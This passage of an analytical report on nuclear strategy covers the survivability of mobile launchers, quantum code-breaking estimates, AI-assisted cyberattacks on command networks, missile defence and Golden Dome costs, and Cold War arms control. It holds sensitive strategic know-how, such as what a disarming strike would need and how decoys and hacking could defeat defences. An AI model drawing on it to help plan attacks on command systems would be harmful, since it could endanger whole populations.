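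A disarming strike must also meet a far higher standard of success. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 dispersed launchers, an attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each, if the outcomes are independent. The most favourable estimate from Iran was about 67 per cent. On this evidence, a disarming strike against a large mobile force that has already dispersed looks infeasible. A force that normally stays in its garrisons depends on getting enough warning to leave them.

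Better surveillance could make that warning period more dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran point out that this is possible even if satellites don't follow launchers continuously. An attacker that sees crews preparing to leave may think it has a last chance to strike before the launchers disperse. Regular peacetime patrols would reduce the temptation to strike.

### Evidence that could settle the question

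The most useful figure would be the share of a dispersed force that an attacker can locate at a single moment, which neither campaign in Iran measured. As with submarines, a military could test this on its own forces, with the crews free to hide as they would in war. The searchers would not know the number of launchers, and at a randomly chosen moment they would have to report the position of every one. Referees would count the launchers missed and the ordinary trucks mistaken for launchers, and measure the error in each reported launcher position.

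Investigators could answer part of the question sooner using records from Iran. By matching each claimed kill to a wreck, they could separate destroyed launchers from trapped or repaired ones. From strike logs, they could learn how many launchers the attackers found before those launchers had fired, and whether software or a person noticed them first. If the attackers found a high share before firing, away from known bases and without drones overhead, that would be a much stronger warning to Russia and China than the total number destroyed.

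## What quantum computing could and could not do to a nuclear force

Quantum computing matters to nuclear strategy mainly because an attacker that can't see a submarine or launcher might still locate it by reading its commanders' messages. A large enough quantum computer could break much, though not all, of the encryption that now protects communications, but no publicly known machine is close to large enough.

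### Computing, communication and sensing

*Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, a study by Krause, Peh and Warren for US Strategic Command, separates quantum technology into computing, communication and sensing, which states can develop independently. Policy texts often discuss the three as if they were one technology.

Quantum magnetometers might detect a submarine at short range, and other quantum sensors could improve navigation. The study cites research suggesting that a submarine's navigation system drifts by about 1.8 km a day without satellite signals, and that quantum sensors could reduce this drift fiftyfold, to about 36 metres. Better navigation would mainly help submarines stay hidden.

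Quantum communication uses particles of light to share encryption keys in a way that exposes eavesdroppers. China launched a satellite, Micius, for this purpose in 2016. The technology protects its owner's messages but doesn't help anyone read a rival's. Krause and colleagues worry that a Chinese quantum network would hamper American intelligence. That would also make a disarming strike on China harder. Several national security agencies see only niche uses for quantum communication, according to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. The technology has a limited range, relies on relay stations that users must trust, and can't prove who sent a message.

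### Why some encryption would break and some would not

Unlike public-key encryption, symmetric encryption requires both sides to hold the same secret key. Public-key methods also make digital signatures possible, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. RSA, a public-key system, relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

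*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on the number 77. Multiplying 18 by itself repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, gives 18, 16, 57 and so on. The remainders reach 1 at the 30th power and then repeat. The 15th power, halfway to the 30th, leaves a remainder of 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11, and 7 × 11 = 77.

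An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the cycle, which is enormous for a real key. A quantum computer can process all the powers at once in a combined state. Reading that state directly would give one random result, so the algorithm first makes the possible results interfere with one another, leaving mostly those that reveal the cycle's length.

Good symmetric encryption has no known cycle of this kind to exploit. The best general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which reduces the number of guesses to roughly its square root. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as an ordinary computer would need to try every 128-bit key.

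Even a 128-bit key would be very hard to break this way, because 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 585,000 years at a million steps a second. Because the steps have to follow one another, a million machines would finish only about a thousand times sooner than one.

Longer keys offer much less protection against Shor's algorithm. According to estimates collected by Żarski and colleagues, an attacker needs only 46 per cent more error-corrected qubits (qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer) to break an RSA key that is 50 per cent longer. Many systems use public-key encryption to agree on a symmetric key and then encrypt the message with that key. An attacker that breaks the public-key step gets the symmetric key, however long it is.

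### How large a machine it would take

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine must combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Recent designs would need roughly 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits to break a 2,048-bit RSA key or a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Today's machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break an encryption key have fallen quickly. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, puts the number below half a million for an elliptic-curve key. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts it below 100,000 for RSA-2048. IonQ, an American manufacturer, and Pappalardo's team, mostly from the French company Alice & Bob, give even lower figures. The table also shows how many keys one machine could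 break running continuously for a year.

| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time per key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1,100 |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | At least 52 |
| RSA-2048 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | A month | 12 |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 116 |
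| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 23,000–29,000 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 8,500 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | IonQ | 20,000 | Under 26 days | At least 14 |

The estimated number of qubits needed for the RSA attack fell from 20 million to under a million because methods improved, while the assumed hardware stayed similar. The lowest estimates also assume better hardware. Pappalardo's team assumes qubits that resist one of the two main kinds of error for about a hundred years, far longer than anyone has measured. If they resisted it for only an hour, the attack would take about 45,000 qubits. The Pinnacle design has to link each qubit to ten others. Google's researchers think a simpler machine with half a million qubits would probably be easier to build, though it would still need more than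 a hundred times as many qubits as today's machines have.

The downward trend in qubit estimates doesn't depend only on companies that build quantum computers, which have an interest in showing that their own designs need few qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) reports that entrants in an open contest reduced one measure of the resources needed for a key step by 86 per cent, and Żarski and colleagues say that AI contributed to this kind of progress. Google's team has stopped publishing the details of its attacks and has instead given a mathematical proof that its design exists. Governments may also keep their best methods secret, so published estimates can't show how far the most advanced state has got.

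### Moving to quantum-resistant encryption

The defence is to replace vulnerable public-key systems with ones that run on ordinary computers and resist every known quantum attack. NIST, the American standards institute, published the first three standards for such systems in August 2024. The US National Security Agency requires the strongest versions of two of them in national security systems, along with a separate kind of signature for software updates. Under the European Union's roadmap, member states should start switching by the end of 2026, finish for high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and switch as many systems as feasible by 2035.

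Commercial software has moved quickly to adopt quantum-resistant encryption. OpenSSH, a widely used program for controlling computers remotely, now uses it by default for key exchange. Progress in armed forces is harder to judge. NATO has adopted a quantum strategy, the US Army has begun research on quantum-resistant encryption for battlefield networks, and researchers have tested the new methods on satellite, aircraft and robot hardware. These examples do not show what share of military systems has switched, and the progress of any nuclear command network has not been established.

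Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can replace key exchange now at little cost, but that digital signatures, low-capacity radio links and old equipment remain difficult. Nuclear forces probably rely heavily on all three, since they must verify that orders are genuine, communicate with remote units and keep equipment for decades.

The new systems could also turn out to be weak. In July 2026, HAWK's designers withdrew their candidate signature system, which had passed two rounds of NIST's review, after researchers found an attack that needed much less computation. In 2022, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, with an ordinary computer. One precaution is to combine old and new encryption, as OpenSSH does, so that an attacker has to break both.

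### What a nuclear command network might expose

The encryption used in nuclear command networks is not established. The National Security Agency's rules suggest that at least some American national security systems rely on public-key methods, and nuclear command systems presumably fall under those rules. But a state can deliver symmetric keys by hand in advance to a small, known group of users, and a careful state would probably protect its launch orders this way. Grover's algorithm would pose little threat to orders encrypted with those keys. Still, the American network has so many separate systems that it probably uses public-key encryption somewhere, perhaps for maintenance or software updates.

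If a rival did depend on vulnerable encryption, the easiest gain would be reading old messages. States can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a suitable machine, and Krause and colleagues think China probably already holds large amounts of such data. New encryption can't protect messages that a rival has already copied. A submarine's position from 2026 would be worthless by the time a rival could decrypt it, but the submarine's patrol habits, the design of its communications or the procedures for dispersing launchers might stay useful for years. American taps on Soviet naval cables revealed this kind of information without a quantum computer.

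The figures in the last column of the table limit how much an attacker could read. If a network uses a new public-key exchange for every conversation, the attacker has to break each one separately, and an attacker whose machine breaks 14 keys a year would have to choose targets carefully. If a network instead protects years of traffic with one RSA key, breaking that key would expose all of it.

Reading live messages in time to act on them takes a much faster machine. Suppose a launcher reports its position and drives off at 40 km/h, and an attacker's missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. If breaking the key takes 23 minutes and planning the attack takes one more, the launcher could be anywhere within 26 km of the reported position when the missile arrives. Covering that area would take at least 75 warheads, each able to destroy launchers within 3 km. If breaking the key took 62 minutes, the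 attacker would need about 300 warheads.

Google's team points out that a quantum computer can do half the work on an elliptic-curve key in advance. That cuts the wait to between 9 and 12 minutes and the number of warheads needed to between 31 and 39. A launcher that does not move after reporting would be much easier to hit.

An attacker planning a disarming strike would need to know every launcher's position at about the same time. If 100 launchers each use their own key, a quantum computer that takes 12 minutes to break a key would need 20 hours to read one report from each launcher. The attacker could build more machines or look for a headquarters message that lists all the positions. Launchers that send no reports would give the attacker nothing to decrypt. Decryption also would not stop a launch order, because the missile crews would have received it before the attacker could read it.

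Forging signatures could do more damage than reading messages. Elliptic-curve signatures protect software updates and the checks that many computers run when they start. An attacker who works out a manufacturer's private signing key could make malicious software look genuine. A signing key may stay in use for years, so even a quantum computer that needs 26 days per key could be enough. The attacker would still have to deliver the software to an isolated military network and make it work there.

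Forging a launch order, or an order to stand down, would be far more serious. The forgery would work only if crews accepted a vulnerable digital signature as sufficient proof, and no public evidence shows that they do. If they also check codes they received in advance, a forged signature alone would fail.

A state has to switch to new encryption before a rival records the secrets it wants to protect, which may be many years before a quantum computer exists. But it can safely replace its digital signatures at any time before such a computer is ready. If it makes both changes in time, an attacker would gain little beyond old information.

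### Targeting, optimisation and materials

Krause and colleagues make the bolder claim that even modest, error-prone quantum computers would significantly improve China's war-gaming, logistics and military decisions. They worry most that China might combine AI with quantum computing to analyse intelligence from several battlefields in real time.

The study's evidence for its claims about planning and AI is thin, consisting of general surveys and a trade magazine article from 2020 and 2021. It also argues that a quantum computer has an advantage wherever there is a lot of data or a vast number of options, because it holds many states at once. Holding many states at once isn't enough for a large advantage. Shor's algorithm can break codes because the underlying math problem has a hidden cycle, and choosing the best targeting plan has no known structure like that.

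Without such structure, Grover's algorithm gives a smaller speedup. It can search a trillion plans in about a million steps instead of a trillion. If each step takes 100 sequential operations of 10 microseconds each, a typical figure for the fast machines in Google's study, the search would take about 1,000 seconds. An ordinary computer checking a billion plans a second would take just as long, and a thousand of them would finish in one second. Real plans would take far more than 100 operations to evaluate, which would slow the quantum computer further. Quantum computers might eventually be faster for much larger searches, but they would still lack the information that matters most, such as the position of a launcher that no sensor has detected.

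The case for chemistry and materials is stronger. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) identifies quantum chemistry and code-breaking as applications with practical value and well-developed estimates of the machines they would need. Molecules follow quantum rules, so a quantum computer can represent some of them more naturally than an ordinary one can. This could conceivably lead to better batteries for underwater drones or better materials for sensors. But a calculation only identifies a promising material, which engineers would still have to make, test and use to build weapons.

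### What this means for stability

Krause and colleagues describe code-breaking as a vulnerability but say that new encryption is "largely" solving it. They consider faster Chinese decisions a much bigger challenge that would probably weaken crisis stability. The evidence supports the opposite ranking. Researchers have worked out the code-breaking threat in detail, and it persists wherever states are slow to change their encryption, whereas the threat from faster decisions is still mostly speculation.

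One study calls Russia's quantum abilities rudimentary and expects them to have little strategic effect. Russia demonstrated a 16-qubit computer in 2023, and the study considers its goal of 1,000 qubits by 2030 unrealistic. The study's latest sources on China are from mid-2024, so it is a poor guide to China's current hardware. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable lists cyber, AI, space-based and advanced conventional weapons as today's emerging technologies but omits quantum computing.

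Quantum computing could still add to fear in a crisis. A state that broke a rival's codes would keep that secret, so the rival couldn't tell whether its codes had been broken. A government that suspected its orders were no longer secure might let local commanders decide when to fire. Changing its encryption early would reduce the pressure to do so without alarming rivals, because new encryption doesn't threaten their weapons.

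It is unclear whether any government has tied its position on arms limits to quantum computing. Leaders have called the technology important. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that relying on other countries' quantum technology would be "a serious threat to national security", but he was arguing for technological independence, not setting a condition for a treaty.

Uncertainty about quantum computing is also a weak reason to refuse a limit on nuclear weapons. A government that fears better missile defences may want more warheads to overcome them, but extra warheads don't make a compromised command network secure. The remedy is new encryption, which a state can adopt without its rivals' agreement and without breaking a cap on warheads or missiles.

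## Whether hacking or missile defence could stop the weapons that survive

An attacker that fails to destroy all of its rival's weapons can escape retaliation only by keeping the order to fire from reaching the crews or by shooting down what they launch. Hacking could help block the order. It rarely depends on breaking encryption, because most intrusions exploit faulty software or careless users.

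### What a command network has to do

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five functions of the American nuclear command network: detecting and assessing an attack, adapting war plans, connecting the president with advisers, sending and carrying out orders, and managing the forces. All five are governed by two rules: crews must always be able to use the weapons when the president orders it, and must never use them otherwise. These rules are in tension because every additional channel for sending orders could also carry a false one.

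The network's satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars and nuclear explosion detectors on other platforms are used to confirm the satellite data. Fixed and mobile command posts receive the warnings, and links on the ground and in space carry orders to the forces. Lalwani said on 80,000 Hours that some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Airborne command posts are hard to track because the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radars. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim weapons at satellites, but it wouldn't help much against a deep bunker, which is hard to destroy even when its location is known.

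Redundancy protects the network only if its parts fail separately. Suppose a launch order can travel by six routes, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 53 per cent chance of blocking all six. If all six run software with the same flaw, a single attack could block them all, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. States therefore use different frequencies and software for different links, and keep some equipment that isn't digital.

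That protection may be shrinking. Hays notes that the United States is only now replacing many analogue parts of its network with digital ones, which are faster and work together better but are open to cyberattack, including through suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of over 60 specialists, also mentions proposals to add commercial systems. Old hardware is harder to attack because copies are difficult to obtain and study, and much of it has no connection through which to attack, though it may contain flaws that nobody has looked for in decades.

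### What AI adds to hacking

AI became much better at hacking in 2026. It can search large amounts of code for flaws, try many approaches at once and adjust quickly to what it finds, work that used to require scarce experts. Against a command network with well over a hundred separate systems, a state that once had enough specialists to study only a handful could now study many more. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network, and the hardest to assess.

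Successful hacks of companies and public agencies are weak evidence that an attacker could break into a nuclear command network. Ordinary networks are connected to the internet, and their owners are often slow to repair known flaws. An attacker needs a person, a supplier or a software update to carry malicious code into an isolated network. Better AI doesn't remove that step, though it might help the attacker choose which supplier to attack.

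The defender can also use AI to search its own systems for flaws. It has the code and wiring diagrams, which the attacker has to guess at, and it can test the systems without starting a war. The Federation of American Scientists lists this search among the less risky uses of AI in nuclear forces. But engineers have to test any change to a nuclear system thoroughly, so repairs will probably lag behind discoveries, and an attacker that finds a flaw too could exploit it before it is fixed.

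An attacker's malicious code also has to stay hidden until the day of the strike. If the defender has a 2 per cent chance of finding it in any week, it has a 65 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5 per cent, the yearly chance rises to 93 per cent. The attacker can't easily tell whether the code is still in place and working, or the defender has found it and is sending back false signals.

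The discovery of a hack could be dangerous for both sides. Spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of intrusion, so a government that finds foreign code in its warning system can't know which its rival intended. During a crisis it may assume sabotage. Easier hacking makes this more likely, because more states and criminals will break into more systems, including some that nuclear and conventional forces may share.

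AI-enabled hacking looks more likely to delay or confuse a response than to prevent one. Delay could be enough if the attacker needs only another half hour to destroy missiles it has already located, but it does little against a submarine that can wait weeks to retaliate.

### Retaliation without a live order

Britain and Russia have both prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander would open it after following set procedures and concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. Its contents are secret, so an attacker can't count on the prime minister having ordered restraint.

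Cutting Britain's communications would bring a submarine commander closer to opening the prime minister's letter of last resort. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to imitate a functioning British government well enough to deceive the commander for the rest of the patrol, which would be much harder than cutting communications.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. It is not publicly settled how much of the decision it leaves to people or how it works today. Perimeter could allow retaliation even after an attack that killed the entire leadership. But the more such a system relies on sensors and software, the more a hacker could interfere with it, and an intruder trying to disable it might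 set it off instead. A British submarine commander, by contrast, can take days to check whether London has been destroyed.

In the United States, officially only the president can authorise nuclear use, so the network has to keep a president or legal successor in contact with the forces. This makes redundancy more important for the United States than for Britain.

### Three chances to hit a missile

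The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases.

| Phase | Duration | What helps the defender | What hinders the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads and decoys are still on board | Interceptors must already be close to the launch site |
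| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes from North Korea | There may be time for several attempts | Light decoys travel on the same path as the warheads |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under 1 minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

The only system now deployed to protect the continental United States from intercontinental missiles works in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each carrying a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by steering into it. The kill vehicle's sensor detects the warhead and the objects around it only as points of light until a few seconds before impact.

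Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon can travel alongside a warhead and look like one to radar and heat sensors. An enemy can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the real target looks like a decoy. A simpler method is saturation, which means firing more missiles than the defender has interceptors. An enemy could also explode a nuclear weapon in space. A one-megaton explosion at 400 km altitude would create a cloud of charged gas over 400 km across, and many tracking radars would have difficulty detecting anything inside or behind it.

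The American interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, under favourable conditions. Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and every successful test was scheduled for a time when sunlight would make the target stand out. When the organisers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor data on the difference in advance. The physicists, who were considering an attack by North Korea rather than Russia or China, concluded that for the next 15 years the system would be unreliable against all but the simplest small attacks.

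The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is slightly more positive. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 financial year, it judges that the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if all the system's sensors are working. The office also lists cyberattack among the five main challenges for American missile defence. A state that fears a first strike could therefore prepare to hack the attacker's defences, just as the attacker might prepare to hack that state's command network.

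Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to whether missile defence could stop the nuclear missiles that survive a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* cites claims that Iron Dome stops 80 to 90 per cent of short-range rockets, but these are slower than intercontinental missiles, and a non-nuclear rocket that gets through does far less damage than a nuclear warhead.

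### How many warheads get through

Suppose 30 warheads survive a first strike, and a defence stops each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. On average, three arrive. The chance of stopping them all is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, and the chance that five or more arrive is 18 per cent. The next table varies the number of surviving warheads and the probability of stopping each one.

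| Chance of stopping each warhead | 3 warheads fired | 30 warheads fired | 300 warheads fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

*Chance that none arrives.*

The United States could not now come close to even 90 per cent against 30 warheads. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, the defender needs three per warhead to pass 90 per cent, or 90 in all. The United States has 44, and decoys make the shortage much worse. The table below compares those 44 interceptors with the 180 in a larger system. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used that system, with its 180 interceptors at three ground sites, to estimate costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

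| Interceptors | Every decoy recognised | One unrecognised decoy per warhead | Nine unrecognised decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 180 | Fewer than 1 | 3 | 20 |

*Average number of warheads that arrive out of 30. Each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender spreads its shots evenly over everything that might be a warhead.*

With 180 interceptors, a country that can recognise decoys would probably lose no cities, compared with perhaps 20 if it cannot. The best figures in the table also depend on interceptors failing independently. If they all share a design flaw, or all misidentify the same balloon as a warhead, firing more of them at a target does not help.

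### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome, and its priorities have become more modest. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that it would focus on stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, mainly links existing systems. The second, due in 2035, is supposed to add newer technology such as lasers.

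The most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. By August, twelve companies had passed the first ground tests, which included propulsion and sending data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests will not begin until 2027. In November the programme's deputy director said its command software had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few details are available.

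Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimated about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do what the president's order describes. In April, the month before CBO published that figure, Guetlein told lawmakers that outside estimates multiply the price of old systems and don't describe what he is building. The budget analyst Todd Harrison agrees that they don't describe what Guetlein is building. In Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), he says the gap can only mean that the government isn't building what the order described, and that $185 billion would buy an incremental improvement. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, so nobody outside can check whether Guetlein or Harrison is right about why the Pentagon's figure is lower.

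Orbital interceptors account for about $743 billion of CBO's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning for why so many are needed. To reach a missile while its engines burn, an interceptor has to orbit only 300 to 500 km up, where it can't stay over one place, so most of the fleet is always too far from the launch to help. CBO's fleet of 7,800 could engage ten missiles launched at once, with perhaps two shots at each, which means only about one satellite in 390 would be in a useful position. Thin air at that altitude also drags the satellites down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

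If 30 surviving missiles launched together from the same region, the satellite fleet could engage about a third of them. Missiles launched one by one would be easier targets, because other satellites would keep arriving overhead. A first strike that kept the victim's crews from coordinating their launches could therefore make the defence more effective.

Guetlein has said he won't put orbital boost-phase interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. Without them, CBO's system would cost $448 billion. Even the smaller programme has no secure funding. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but most of the money requested for 2027 depended on a special budget bill that now looks unlikely to pass. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was in jeopardy. In November, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and asked for an independent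 cost estimate.

### What AI could improve

AI could predict a missile's path sooner and recommend a response faster, which matters most in the boost phase. If an interceptor must hit a missile within three minutes of launch, and detecting the launch and deciding to fire take one minute, halving that delay gives the interceptor 150 seconds of flight instead of 120. It can then cover an area about 1.6 times as large, so the defender needs roughly a third fewer satellites. CBO's estimate of 7,800 satellites would fall to about 5,000, which would still defend against only ten missiles.

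Telling decoys from warheads offers a much larger gain, as the table of interceptors and decoys shows. Software can combine radar and heat measurements over many minutes to detect small differences in how objects spin, cool or reflect. It would need good sensors along the objects' whole path, and the physicists found that today's network isn't well suited to this. It would also need realistic examples to learn from, which rivals can withhold or falsify. The Pentagon's testing office says that rivals are developing new threats faster than the United States can build test targets and simulations to represent them. A defender might discover only during a war that its software can't recognise decoys.

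Cheaper interceptors would change the cost-exchange ratio, as Pimpale argues, but official cost estimates are much higher than his. He estimates $20 billion for 100,000 orbital interceptors, or $200,000 each, while CBO assumes an average of $22 million. Launch costs account for little of the gap, because they make up less than 5 per cent of CBO's figure. Even if AI cut the price of a satellite to a tenth, CBO's fleet would still cost about $7 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

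Ground-based interceptors have been getting more expensive. Those in service cost about $70 million each. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion over the lifetime of their successor, for 31 interceptors including those used in tests, or about $580 million each. Much of that presumably pays for development, the kind of work Pimpale expects AI to make cheap, so AI could save money, but the saving would not help interceptors deal with decoy balloons.

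### Why a weak defence can look dangerous

If a state with no decoys fires 400 warheads at a defence with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, the defence stops about 24 and 376 arrive. If a first strike has already destroyed all but ten of the warheads, the same defence has about a 72 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A defence that does little against an intact arsenal could therefore determine whether a state can retaliate after a first strike.

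A 72 per cent chance of success would not tempt a government that felt safe. If it would lose 1,000 from retaliation and 1 from the act of attacking, it would need to gain about 390 from success to justify a strike. But if it would also lose 1,000 from being attacked, it would do better to strike first once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 28 per cent. Without the defence, ten warheads would be certain to arrive.

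These calculations overstate how well interceptors would work because they ignore decoys and flaws that the interceptors share. A state facing such defences can't safely rely on these weaknesses, because it has to plan decades ahead and the defences may improve. The American Physical Society points out that a missile defence affects rivals at once, even though it protects decisively only when it is almost perfect. The United States has plans for up to several hundred ship-based interceptors, of a type that destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a 2020 test. That would be many more than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike, and the society thinks this gives China a reason to enlarge and diversify its arsenal. Russia has developed weapons that avoid such defences altogether, including the Poseidon underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

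CBO expects Russia or China to be able to overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion system with the weapons they have now, but says the strategic consequences depend on how capable those countries think the system is. Golden Dome's new priorities could in principle reassure them, because a defence that protects American leaders from a surprise attack makes American retaliation more certain and reduces the pressure to launch on warning, without threatening anyone's ability to retaliate against cities. But interceptors that can protect Washington from a small surprise attack can also protect it from a small retaliatory strike, and Russia and China cannot know how many the United States will have by 2035.

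## How states have bargained over nuclear forces while technology was changing

Governments also worried during the Cold War about how missile defences might develop. If nuclear states accept limits only after a technology matures, their past agreements should have come after both sides knew what the newest weapons could do. The table lists the main decisions that Washington and Moscow made while an important technology was still unsettled.

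| Year | Decision | Unsettled technology | Its state at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Both capped missile defences | Interceptors | First systems built or under construction |
| 1972 | Both capped missile launchers but left multiple warheads free | Multiple warheads | In service in the United States only |
| 1987 | Both gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missile defence in space | Research |
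| 1991 | Both agreed to cut long-range weapons | Missile defence in space | Research and early tests |
| 2002 | The United States left the 1972 cap on defences, and both agreed to cut deployed warheads | Defence against small attacks | Flight tests |
| 2010 | Both capped deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 | Defence against small attacks | In service but unreliable |

In each of these years the two governments accepted some limit on nuclear weapons, though not always on the new technology. The United States expected to lead in that technology each time, so the record is better evidence of how a leader and a follower bargain than of how equally uncertain rivals do.

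### Interceptors and multiple warheads in 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, allowing the Soviet Union 1,618 intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. An official history from the U.S. Department of Defense attributes this gap to America's technological advantage, which included more warheads and more accurate missiles.

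Neither country had a defence that could stop a full attack. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the cap on missile defences was meant to keep an aggressor from believing it could attack by surprise and then block the retaliation. Nixon also had a domestic reason to agree. The Senate had saved the American system by a single vote in 1969, so he was giving up a defence Congress might not have funded anyway.

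Multiple warheads are a better test of the claim about waiting, because the two governments chose not to limit them. The United States began testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1968, and by 1972 it had them in service while the Soviet Union did not. Kissinger told senators that June that America would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement, even if Moscow developed the same technology. In private, Nixon had told his military chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) also cites a letter in which Kissinger's deputy counted about 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet ones.

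Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, had argued in 1969 for a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. He warned that leaving a weapon unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on its largest missile by 1978, but Moscow began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. The United States still had more warheads when the Interim Agreement ran out in 1977, as Kissinger had forecast. But the Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more, and they increasingly threatened American silos.

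Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The White House didn't want to give up the only long-range weapons programme that Congress was funding, and it doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. He also said that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban, but this is only partly convincing. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version would have let Moscow continue testing until it caught up.

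Nixon and Kissinger refused to ban multiple warheads on missiles because they felt sure of a US lead, not because they were waiting to find out what the technology could do. The lead turned out to be shorter than they expected. The United States and Russia didn't agree to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles until 1993, in the START II treaty, and that ban never took effect.

### Missile defence in space and the treaties of 1987 and 1991

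In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that critics called "Star Wars". It explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. In 1987 the American Physical Society judged that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether the beam weapons could be effective.

At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge nuclear cuts. The talks collapsed when Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand that the US missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, stay in the laboratory for ten years. This is probably the best Cold War example of an immature technology blocking an agreement on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted to restrict the technology before it matured and Reagan wanted to keep developing it, so neither was waiting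 for more information.

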